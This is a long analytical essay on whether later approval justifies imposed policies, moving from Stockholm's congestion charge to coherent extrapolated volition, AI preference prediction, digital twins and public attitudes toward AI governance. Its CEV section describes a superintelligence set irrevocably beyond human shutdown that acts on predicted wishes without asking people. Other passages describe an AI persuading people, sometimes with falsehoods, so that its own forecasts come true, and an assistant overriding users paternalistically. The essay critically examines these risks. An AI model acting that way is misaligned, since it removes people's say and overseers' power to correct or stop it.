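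Even approval that is sincere and that nobody manufactured may fail to justify the original act. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman discusses a teenager deciding whether to have a baby. If she has it, she will love the child and be glad she did, but this does not show that having a baby at her age was a good decision. Villagization created similar attachments. Carlitz and colleagues found that men in the affected age group were about 6 percentage points more likely to marry outside their ethnic group where villagization was one standard deviation higher. A man who loves his wife may be glad of the move that led him to meet her and still think that officials had no right to burn his father's house.

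Another difficulty is that consent normally gives permission, which an official needs before he acts. If people approve five years later, they may be forgiving him rather than giving him permission. Someone who thinks the decision was hers to make can consistently say that it turned out well and that he should have asked.

Adaptive preferences make the problem sharper, because they can form without indoctrination. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People who cannot escape a rule may similarly come to like it, because resenting it forever is tiring. Elster contrasts this with learning from experience. Someone who has tried both town and country life and learned that she prefers the country should still prefer it when a flat in town becomes available. If she only adapted to having no choice, her preference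 may change once she has one.

Events in Iran and Stockholm came close to testing this. When the police stopped enforcing Iran's ban on the veil in 1941, many women put their veils back on. Stockholm's charge had been off for about seven weeks when the city voted, yet the share in favour was the same as during the trial. Seven weeks may be too short for old habits to return, and voters may still have thought of the charge as normal, but drivers could again cross the charging boundary for free.

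### A test for later endorsement

Approval is good evidence for a measure only if people could have withheld it. That suggests five conditions, each of which guards against one of the problems above. The measure must be reversible, because people tend to accept what they can't change. Alternatives must remain visible, because people who know nothing else can't compare the measure with anything. Critics must be free to speak, so that silence isn't mistaken for agreement. The authority must not control the information people get, whether through schools, newspapers or persuasive AI. And people must be able to reject the measure in a vote that binds the authority.

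| Condition | Stockholm | Villagization |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Yes: the charge stopped before the vote, and a no would have ended it | Hardly: people had lost their old houses, and officials sent some of those who left back |
| Alternatives visible | Yes: voters remembered 2005 | Less and less, as children grew up in the villages |
| Critics may speak | Yes: opposition parties and much of the press attacked the charge | Hardly: there was one legal party until 1992 |
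| Information not controlled | Mostly: there was an official evaluation, but also an independent press | No: the state ran the schools and the leading newspapers |
| Real vote | Yes | No |

Stockholm meets the conditions, with reservations. The evaluation was thorough, and Eliasson's overview, *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014), mentions almost 30 separate reports on matters from travel times to emissions. But the vote came after the trial, which suited the charge's supporters, and only the city's own result counted. Several surrounding municipalities also held votes, and when all the votes are added together, a majority opposed the charge. These municipalities were not typical, since they all had centre-right majorities and polls had already shown that their residents were opposed. Still, their residents also paid to drive into the city. Gothenburg fails the last condition because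 its politicians held a vote and then overruled the result.

Villagization meets almost none of these criteria. Tanzanians could, however, vote for other parties by the time of the surveys, and people schooled in the villages were still more respectful of the state, which is some evidence that they were not just pretending to respect a one-party government. But they had formed those attitudes in that government's classrooms, and the surveys asked about authority in general. A better test would describe the forced moves to them, including what their parents had objected to, and ask whether the government should have had the power to order the moves.

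Even when people later approve an imposed measure, their approval is limited. The referendum gave Stockholm's politicians a mandate to charge drivers from 2007 onward, though 47% of voters said no. It did not cancel the mayor's promise or mean that people had agreed to the seven-month trial. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose an unpopular policy because voters will like it afterwards, and says his findings cannot settle the matter. Stockholm's trial was easier to defend because the politicians had set an end date and agreed to be bound by the vote. If the forecast of later approval had been wrong, the charge would have ended after seven months.

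## AI systems designed to act on idealised preferences

Stockholm's politicians had to guess whether residents would come to like the congestion charge. An advanced AI might predict such reactions in detail, and the best-known proposal for acting on its predictions is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the starting goal for a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. Such a machine would affect everyone alive, whether or not they had agreed to it.

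### The wish the AI would predict

Yudkowsky's first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. This is the simplest kind of informed preference, and Fred would agree as soon as somebody opened the boxes.

CEV goes much further, to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, and were more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his extrapolated volition would leave out the killing. The extrapolation also assumes that people had "grown up farther together", so the AI would have to predict how they would influence one another as well as what each would conclude alone.

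Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an idealised preference to the real person. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the preference attributed to her incomprehensible. Sobel's and Rosati's doubts about fully informed advisers matter more as the distance grows.

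### When extrapolated people disagree

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of a machine that would kill everyone to make paperclips. Nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes would favour stopping the machine but would still differ over pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the killing and not interfere with people's choice of toppings.

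Agreement also depends on how strongly people want something. In the original essay, a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. Yudkowsky also suggested that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. But he revised the essay within days and no longer treated these rules as necessary at the start. Extrapolated humanity might still choose them, but a dissenting minority could not count on that.

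Where the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI would leave the options open. If it could not work out what humanity wanted, it would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. The programmers could then try another reasonable definition of what people want, but they would get only about three attempts, because with many more they could keep going until they found a result they liked.

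Yudkowsky accepts that agreement can be dangerous too, since 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refuses to build in a bill of rights, because the programmers might choose the wrong rights and would be imposing them on everyone. His main safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. The programmers may likewise stop the project but not adjust its results: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." But he expects that at some point they will set the AI "irrevocably in motion", after which they can no longer stop it.

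Arbital describes a further check, in which the AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors to predict whether they would veto the result for humanity as a whole. If they would, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would use unchecked power with no concern for others. If it predicted that the contributors would reject that result too, it would shut down safely. At each stage the AI would rely on predictions of what people would want, without asking them. Arbital warns against attempting any of this with a first advanced AI.

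### Acceptance, and why he did not want a vote

One objection is that an extrapolated wish has no authority over a person until she accepts it. Somebody who knows better can explain, or offer to compensate her if she tries the alternative and regrets it, but should not carry out her supposed wish against her will. This is close to Enoch's point about sovereignty. The objection applies even to Fred, since the AI could open the boxes and let him see what is inside.

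Yudkowsky accepts much of this for dealings between humans. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that people predict one another badly and are too eager to interfere for others' own good. He would not trust a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He writes that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no duty to adopt its opinions. Under Estlund's distinction, the AI would claim no authority and would need only permission to act. But a superintelligence could act without anyone obeying it, so denying it authority would not protect people who object.

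He does not rely on current votes because people often choose things they would predictably regret. As they become wiser, their decisions and volitions should converge, and they could then vote directly. He also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the country of 2000, including its abolition of slavery and acceptance of interracial marriage.

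This is a good argument against letting today's opinions bind people forever, but a weaker one against asking people at all. Enslaved Americans could not vote in 1800, and counting their actual wishes would have strengthened the case for abolition without extrapolating anyone's preferences.

He also guesses that the AI would harm people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. But people who cannot see the reasoning cannot correct its mistakes about them. They also have no chance to be persuaded by it and so give actual rather than hypothetical consent.

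### Inferring motives from behaviour

Existing systems make much more modest predictions. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns screenshots of people's computer use into factual observations, groups these to infer motives, and then looks for motives that recur over several days. For example, if a student asks an AI to do her homework but also keeps reading about the subject, the system might infer that she wants to learn but has taken on too much.

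Nine people gave 174 ratings, from −3 to +3, of statements about themselves. The inferred motives scored 1.30 for accuracy, against 1.72 for a rival system's more factual statements, a difference that was not statistically significant. The motives scored much higher than the rival's statements for revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37). In a second test with 12 people, an assistant guided by these motives proposed actions that met users' underlying needs better than an ordinary assistant's did (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale). Users found the two assistants equally useful for the task at hand.

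These are small studies, and people tend to recognise themselves in flattering or vague descriptions. The system also made mistakes. It told one participant that cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed, but did not see the tension as a problem. The system had observed his behaviour correctly but judged it by a value he did not share. An assistant acting on that judgement might have started declining dinner invitations for him. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a "risk of paternalism".

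### Predicting patients' choices

The case for acting on a prediction is strongest when nobody can ask the person. If a patient cannot decide and left no instructions, her relatives usually try to choose as she would have. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that relatives often predict badly and find the responsibility very stressful. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls them no more reliable than chance, which is probably too pessimistic, since a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted correctly 68% of the time.

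*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* describes the first machine-learning predictor of such choices, based on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One version used only demographic facts, another used information that hospitals usually hold, and a third added richer information about the person's own preferences. A more personal design would train a language model on a patient's messages and social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that if the patient left relevant evidence of her wishes, people can consult it directly, and that if she did not, the model has little evidence to use.

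All of these predictors are hard to check where they would matter most. Researchers can ask healthy people about imagined illnesses, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients later changed their preferences unpredictably. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that once a patient has lost the capacity to decide, nobody can learn the true answer. Funer and Hempeler (2026) want more investment in digital tools that help people record their wishes in advance directives before they fall ill. One important advantage of a directive over a prediction is that the patient actually gave it.

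### Standing in for survey respondents

Researchers also use language models as "digital twins", which answer questions as a particular person would. They often score a twin against the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of her answers two weeks later and her twin matches 68.8% of them, the twin scores 0.688/0.80 = 0.86. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports these scores from one study:

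| What the model predicted | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers to the General Social Survey, from an interview and surveys | 0.86 |
| The same answers, from an interview only | 0.83 |
| The same answers, from demographic facts only | 0.74 |
| Personality test answers | 0.80 |
| Choices in economic games | 0.66 |

Much of the accuracy on the social survey comes from knowing what sort of person the respondent is. The twins did worst in the games, where people act instead of giving opinions.

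*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers per person. Basic twins built from this data predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, or 87.7% of the accuracy that people's own consistency would allow, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, November 2026) reports that organising the data better raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points for 100 respondents. The study used two small models, so larger ones may do better.

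A model can also predict a population's overall opinion accurately while misjudging many of its members. If 60 of 100 people favour a law, a program that picks 60 names at random gets the total exactly right but classifies only 52 people correctly on average. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model given a person's answers to some questions can predict their answers to quite different ones. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) cites evidence that simulated answers can have plausible averages but distort how much people vary. An authority that relied on such answers might not notice a minority that strongly objects.

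All these scores compare predictions with what people said or did. CEV requires predicting what people would say after learning and reflecting far more than anyone has, and no answers exist to check those predictions against. A twin that scored a perfect 1.0 would reproduce a person's present opinions, including any she would give up on reflection.

### What changes when an AI does the imposing

Better prediction could prevent some of the mistakes that ruined earlier schemes. An AI that had studied the farms of Karagwe would probably not have moved the farmers to the hilltops. But even a perfect prediction would not have given the farmers a say in the decision, and having a say made the students in Dal Bó's experiment more willing to cooperate.

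An AI can also make its own prediction come true. Suppose it forecasts that 70% of residents would support a heating limit if informed, and then talks to them until 70% do. The forecast seems correct, but a persuasive system could have produced the same result for a bad policy. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested political persuasion by chatbots on about 77,000 people in Britain. The training and instructions that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A system that developers reward for winning approval may therefore win some of that approval with falsehoods.

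*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI systems show uncertainty and trade-offs, because people may treat a system that always sounds certain as an authority. Letting a rival system argue the other side to a random half of the residents would also help. If residents' opinions depended mainly on which system they had talked to, their approval would be weak evidence about the heating limit itself.

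Strong enforcement removes another source of evidence about what people want. German inspectors could never check every living room, but thermostat software could hold them all at 21°C. Every household would comply whether the rule suited it or not, so compliance would be even weaker evidence than Tanzania's village registers. When people hoarded light bulbs or neglected communal plots, officials could at least see that they objected. If nobody can override the thermostat, officials get no such sign and may first learn of people's anger at an election.

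An AI's mistakes can also reach everyone at once. Suppose 100 districts have separate planners, each with a 5% chance of choosing a harmful scheme. On average five districts are harmed, and the others can see what went wrong and avoid it. If one AI with the same 5% chance of error plans for all of them, the average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that no district is harmed and a 5% chance that all 100 are. The mistake would also be harder to recognise, because there would be no unaffected district to compare with.

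### Who may set an AI's values

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare leaving an AI's rules to experts in ethics with letting the people affected decide. They start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values and about whether questions of value have correct answers. They argue that if someone could show that certain rules were correct, this would justify imposing them. Since nobody can, supporters of the democratic approach hope that a fair procedure will justify the rules instead. Enoch would probably say that even proof is not enough, since his daughter may be right about the salt and still wrong him by withholding it.

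The philosophers are more worried about coercion than about authority. A car that will not go above a certain speed restricts the driver without giving her an order. Any coercion comes from whoever chose the car's rules, and whether there is any depends on the alternatives. If your AI assistant refuses to buy meat but you can use a different assistant or walk to the shop, you are no more coerced than by a supermarket that sells only vegan food. But if that assistant is the only practical way to shop, its refusal may amount to coercion.

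A practical way for regulators to prevent coercion is to make sure that people can choose among AIs with different values. This works equally well if experts wrote the rules, so it weakens the argument that only democracy can prevent illegitimate coercion. It does not help with a law that builds a heating limit into every thermostat, or with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which would put one system in charge of the whole world.

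Steingrüber and Baum also find problems with the democratic approach. People may reject the voting rules, and a vote to settle that dispute would need rules too. The values everyone agrees on may be too few to guide an AI, and adding more would bring back the coercion that agreement was meant to avoid. They expect a mixture of expert judgement and public participation will often work best, provided no single AI has a monopoly.

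Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to help people flourish as well as to avoid harming them. This aim makes paternalism more tempting. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user asks a system to hold her to her own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. For example, a smoker might ask her assistant never to order cigarettes. The distinction becomes less clear if she later changes her mind and tells it to buy some. They ask when an AI may resist what a user says she wants, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing, but they do not settle either question. They prefer many centres of decision-making to a single company or government that sets values for everyone.

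Some AI developers have also consulted the public. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited about 1,000 people to draft principles for an Anthropic model. The resulting model showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed as well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its rules where respondents disagreed with it, but rejected some proposals as too risky. These exercises gave participants influence, but the companies kept the final decision, and most users took no part.

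### A formal rule for collective consent

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a more precise answer from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Each voter ranks a set of options and marks which ones she finds acceptable. The paper's rules then determine which options have society's consent, which could be all of them or none. Somebody else chooses among those that pass.

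An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it imposes too much on a minority, or because a clearly better option exists. In particular, if everyone accepts some option, any option that someone rejects should fail.

The minority rule works as follows. A group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. Let b be the share of all options that everyone in the group prefers, g the size of the group, n the number of voters and a the number who accept the disputed option. In the basic version, the group can block the option if:

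b > 1 − g/n

A larger group needs a smaller b, so it can block more. The version that the theorists favour replaces n with a:

b > 1 − g/a

This makes unpopular options easier to block, and guarantees that whatever passes has the support of at least half the voters.

Suppose 100 households share a heating system run by an AI and consider five policies. Seventy of them want strict limits and accept the last three policies in the table. The other 30 want as little control as possible and accept the first three. The 30 rank the policies from the top of the table to the bottom, and the 70 rank them in reverse.

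| Policy | Households accepting it | b for those who reject it | Basic version | Favoured version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30 | 0.80 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Advice to stay below 21°C | 30 | 0.60 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 21°C limit that households can override | 100 | – | Passes | Passes |
| 21°C limit without an override | 70 | 0.60 | Passes | Blocked |
| 19°C limit without an override | 70 | 0.80 | Blocked | Blocked |

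For the 30 objectors, the threshold is 1 − 30/100 = 0.70 in the basic version and 1 − 30/70 ≈ 0.57 in the favoured one. They can therefore block the 19°C limit in both versions, but the 21°C limit only in the favoured version. Both limits would have passed under a simple majority rule.

Dong and colleagues also tested the rules on existing data. In one dataset, people judged four AI responses to each of 319 ethical prompts. For 50 prompts, majority approval passed a response that a minority could have blocked under the basic rule. For 52 prompts, the basic rule passed a response that fewer than half the people accepted. The favoured version avoided both problems.

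The result depends heavily on who writes the list of options. If an official adds a 17°C limit that the 30 objectors like even less, they then prefer only three of the six options to the 21°C limit without an override. Their b falls to 0.50, so they can no longer block that option, although nobody has changed their mind. The third principle would still exclude it here, because everyone accepts the limit with an override, but few real disputes offer an option that everyone accepts.

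Voters can manipulate the rule too. The theorists assume that people answer truthfully, but a household that merely dislikes a limit could call it unacceptable to help block it. The rule can also reject every option, and someone must then decide how to heat the building.

Even when the rule works as intended, it does not show that each person has consented. If only ten households objected to the 19°C limit, they could not block it under the minority rule, and the limit might receive "societal consent" despite their refusal. The theorists say that readers may think of this as "approval" instead. If an AI filled in the rankings from its own predictions, nobody would have given even their approval.

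### Opt-outs, trials and ratification votes

Familiar safeguards address some of the problems that a voting formula leaves open:

| Safeguard | What it gives people who object | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Minority veto | A large enough group can stop a policy | Small groups lose, and the list of options matters |
| Opt-out | Each person can refuse for herself | It cannot work where everyone must share the result |
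| Reversible trial | People can judge the policy from experience | They may adapt to it or come to depend on it |
| Ratification vote | Voters can reject the policy before or after a trial | A narrow majority can overrule everyone else |

An opt-out comes closest to respecting a person's own decision, and it also lets the AI's designers learn from refusals again. If half the households override the 21°C limit in its first week, the designers learn that the AI misjudged either the facts or what people want. The opt-out has to be easy, because if it required an hour-long form, the opt-out rate would mostly reflect how patient people are. An opt-out would not help someone who objects to an AI that manages a power grid, because she shares the grid with everyone else.

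A ratification vote tests an AI's forecast directly and gives people a say, which a prediction alone does not. CEV has no such vote, and its Last Judge could approve a result that most living people would reject. A system could combine ratification with a minority veto, so that 53% of voters could not impose something the other 47% find intolerable.

Trials are most useful when forecasts are uncertain, but a trial of an AI may be hard to reverse. Stockholm could switch off its congestion charge because the roads still worked without it. If a city let an AI run its hospitals or power grid for a year, the people who used to run them might have left by the end. To keep the trial reversible, the city would have to keep paying enough of them to take over again.

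## How the public responds to decisions made by AI

Researchers studying how people would react to being governed by an AI usually have to ask about a hypothetical one. The answers are evidence of perceived legitimacy, but not of whether an AI would have the right to decide, and they are weak evidence of how people would behave once an AI was making the decisions.

### An AI sets the budget

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 572 volunteers from a German survey panel read a short text about the European Union's annual budget. Some read that EU politicians decided it, some that an AI decided it alone, and some that an AI proposed it and politicians approved it. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, so only the decision-maker differed. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were than when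 politicians decided alone, on scales from 1 to 5.

| What people rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians approve |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can take part and have influence | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The process is fair and appropriate | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| The budget will achieve its goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| I accept the decision and agree with it | −0.35 | No clear difference |

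People liked the same budget less when an AI chose it than when EU politicians did, although the effects were small to moderate. They gave the politicians only 1.90 out of 5 on whether citizens could take part, and they rated the AI even lower. When politicians approved the AI's budget, the gap in ratings disappeared on everything except citizens' influence, where part of it remained. The volunteers were better educated than the public and answered in April 2019, long before most people had used a chatbot.

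A later experiment came closer to testing an authority that acts on predicted wishes. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Either a council of citizens selected the sites, or an AI did so using technical data and information on how far local people would accept turbines. A regional authority made the final decision in both cases. People rated their chance to influence the process 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale when the AI selected the sites, but they found it about as fair, effective and acceptable as the council.

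This counts against the idea that people always resent having their views inferred. Respondents noticed that they had less say, but this hardly affected their acceptance. The result may depend on the authority having final approval, since no group read about an AI that decided alone. Respondents answered in the summer of 2022. They only read about a council, so neither group had spoken to anyone. A real council might have won more acceptance, as voting did when students and villagers took part in it.

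AI may also help people accept a decision they dislike by showing them why others want it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviews people about their experiences of a policy issue. Other people can then explore those experiences on a screen, next to the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, and using the display made the decisions seem more legitimate. Participants learned things about their opponents that they would not have learned from a forecast of majority opinion alone.

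### More trust and less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, looked at more routine decisions. They showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom three descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing people on bail. Each description had five versions, assigned at random. The versions said either that officials did the work or that AI did it with clear benefits, and some of the AI versions added a warning. After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the country was losing control of important government decisions, and that anonymous forces made the decisions affecting their lives.

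| What people read | Average sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
| The same, but the government comes to depend on AI | 5.43 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| The same, but it is hard to see how the AI decides | 5.43 |

The favourable description of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 out of 7, but it also made people feel less in control, which an official who measured only trust would have missed. With any of the three warnings, trust fell below its level when officials did the work, and about two-thirds or more of people wanted the state to use less AI. The share of people who scored above the middle of the scale for feeling a loss of control rose from 45% when officials did the work to 82% when people read about dependence.

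Wuttke and colleagues expect a "failure by success", in which governments adopt AI because it works well and then lose public support as people learn about its drawbacks. The experiment makes this plausible but does not show that it will happen. Participants did not read a warning about human officials, who can also be hard to challenge or understand. They also did not read about officials who had become faster without AI, so the rise in trust may reflect better service more than approval of AI. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) found similarly mixed views outside the laboratory. More than four in ten people thought AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer were confident that governments would put proper safeguards in place.

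Being managed by AI may change people's opinions of it less than expert information does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, who randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human manager or an "AI boss". The AI boss affected workers' satisfaction and performance, but weeks later it had not changed their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education. New information from experts did change people's views. This is a reason to doubt that people would come to accept an AI government as Stockholm came to accept its congestion charge, though a temporary job is very different from a law that applies to everyone.

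### When people prefer the AI

People are more willing to accept an AI when they distrust the person it would replace. In 2024, for *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel asked about 2,500 Americans whether an AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Donald Trump, a Republican, had appointed the bank's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link him to either party. Support for the AI was higher among people who read that a president from the opposing party had appointed Powell. Among those whose view of his allegiance changed, the researchers estimate that support rose by over 45%.

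Race can affect support in a similar way. *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on cameras that automatically catch drivers running red lights. Black Americans supported the cameras significantly more than white Americans did, specifically when the researchers first drew attention to the racial make-up of the local police. Drivers who expect police officers to treat them unfairly may see the cameras as protection.

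People may also prefer AI for reasons other than distrust. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports an online experiment in which over 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a person to redistribute earnings, but worry about biased decisions did not explain the choice. General distrust of politics also doesn't reliably push people toward AI. In the wind turbine study, people who trusted politicians more gave higher ratings to both ways of choosing the sites. AI seems to appeal to people when they expect a particular rival to be unfair and believe the AI is neutral. An AI that set interest rates would probably lose much of that appeal if voters learned that the party they oppose had chosen its goals.

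People who support AI decision-making in a survey may not vote for it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that more than 60% of people in a 2024 study would approve of giving an AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. It also describes Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, where a candidate ran for mayor on a promise to let an AI govern. Support fell between elections, and in 2022 the "AI mayor" received only 516 votes. Voters may have disliked the candidate or thought the campaign was a stunt, so the result is weak evidence of how the public views AI government.

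### England's A-level grades

In 2020 an algorithm made decisions about students' A-level grades across England. A-levels are the exams most English school-leavers need for university, and the government had cancelled that summer's because of the pandemic. Teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. As officials expected, the teachers' grades were generous, and would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third.

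To prevent this, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model. Except for small groups, it predicted how many students at a school would have earned each grade, using the school's results in previous years and the current students' earlier exam results. It then assigned those grades in the order the teachers had ranked the students. Suppose a teacher thought that five students in a class of 20 deserved an A, but the model predicted only two. The student ranked third would get a B, however good her work was. The use of schools' past performance led to charges of bias, as Sidhu and colleagues note, because a strong student at a school with weak results could be held back by earlier students' results.

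When students received their results on 13 August, about 39% of grades in England were lower than the teachers' assessments. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and some chanted obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August the government abandoned the calculated grades. Students received their teacher's grade, or the calculated one if it was higher.

The model predicted students' exam results, not what they would have wanted if they had been well informed. The case therefore cannot show how people would respond to an AI that acted on their informed preferences. It is also poor evidence that people prefer human judgement to algorithms, because the teachers' grades were predictions too, and they were higher. If the model's grades had been higher, the crowds might have demanded those instead.

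Some of the same problems could still arise when an AI predicts people's preferences. The model was meant to keep national results close to those of earlier years, and it did, but each student needed it to be right about her. Similarly, an AI can predict majority opinion correctly and be wrong about many individuals. The students also had no chance to prove the prediction wrong before it took effect. They could appeal on narrow grounds or sit exams in the autumn, but most university courses would have started by the time the new results came out. If an AI discounted someone's refusal as uninformed and acted at once, that person could also only try to correct the decision afterwards.

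The backlash was unusually quick because students all learned their grades on the same day and could compare them with what their schools had expected, and because universities were about to give students' places away. It also succeeded because the government had another set of grades ready. When an AI makes one person's benefit payment a little lower each month, people have no shared date on which to protest, and the government may have no alternative ready.

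### Unease about AI and objections to being overruled

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% said so and 2% said it was moving too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a YouGov (2026) poll in early May, 71% said too fast and 2% too slowly. When YouGov asked a similar question at the end of the month, majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) thought AI was advancing too quickly.

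These polls measure unease about AI, which has many causes besides objections to AI making decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% of Americans worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. Someone with that worry can still be happy for software to assess her taxes. Enthusiasm is also an unreliable guide, since a person who uses AI all day may refuse to let it decide how she lives.

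The same caution applies to differences between regions. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous, but being excited about a product doesn't mean consenting to its authority. An older IE University survey covered authority more directly. About 75% of respondents in China would replace some politicians with AI, the highest share of any country surveyed, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). The newspaper suggests this is unsurprising if people judge rulers more by results than by elections. But Chinese respondents would not be giving up competitive national elections, so their answers may mean something different from those of French respondents.

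Nationality may also matter less than it appears to. Sidhu and colleagues gave 17,000 people in 16 mostly rich countries eight reasons for governments to use algorithms. The share who accepted most of the reasons ranged from 44% in France to 67% in Italy, but age, education, gender and income explained most of the variation between countries.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked more directly about being overruled. It surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries and asked them to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Doubts about AI's competence should not explain these answers, although some respondents may not have believed the premise.

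Much of the objection to AI making decisions seems to be an objection to anyone else making them. When the survey asked how people would like community decisions handled, few wanted to leave them to anyone else, whether an AI (3.7%) or another person (8.4%). About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they made the decision themselves. The people surveyed were mostly young, urban and used to the internet, so they were probably more comfortable with AI than the world's population is. They also did not trust politicians much. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that, in a year of earlier surveys, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives and 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them, so thinking that an AI would decide better is evidently not the same as wanting it to decide.

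### The November 2026 dispute

Some people who build AI think that handing it authority would be justified if it made sufficiently better decisions than people do. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Mills reported that, according to people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball, who leads a team on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that many people who work on AI safety expect this handover, but that only some of them welcome it.

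Executives at rival companies had already spoken up for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had said earlier that month that curing cancer but losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be a terrible sales pitch, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports.

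Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, saying that efficiency justifies neither autocracy nor rule by AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei thinks letting AI govern society is a terrible idea, but has mixed views on letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and the Straits Times pointed out that Amodei did not address his remarks from February, when he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

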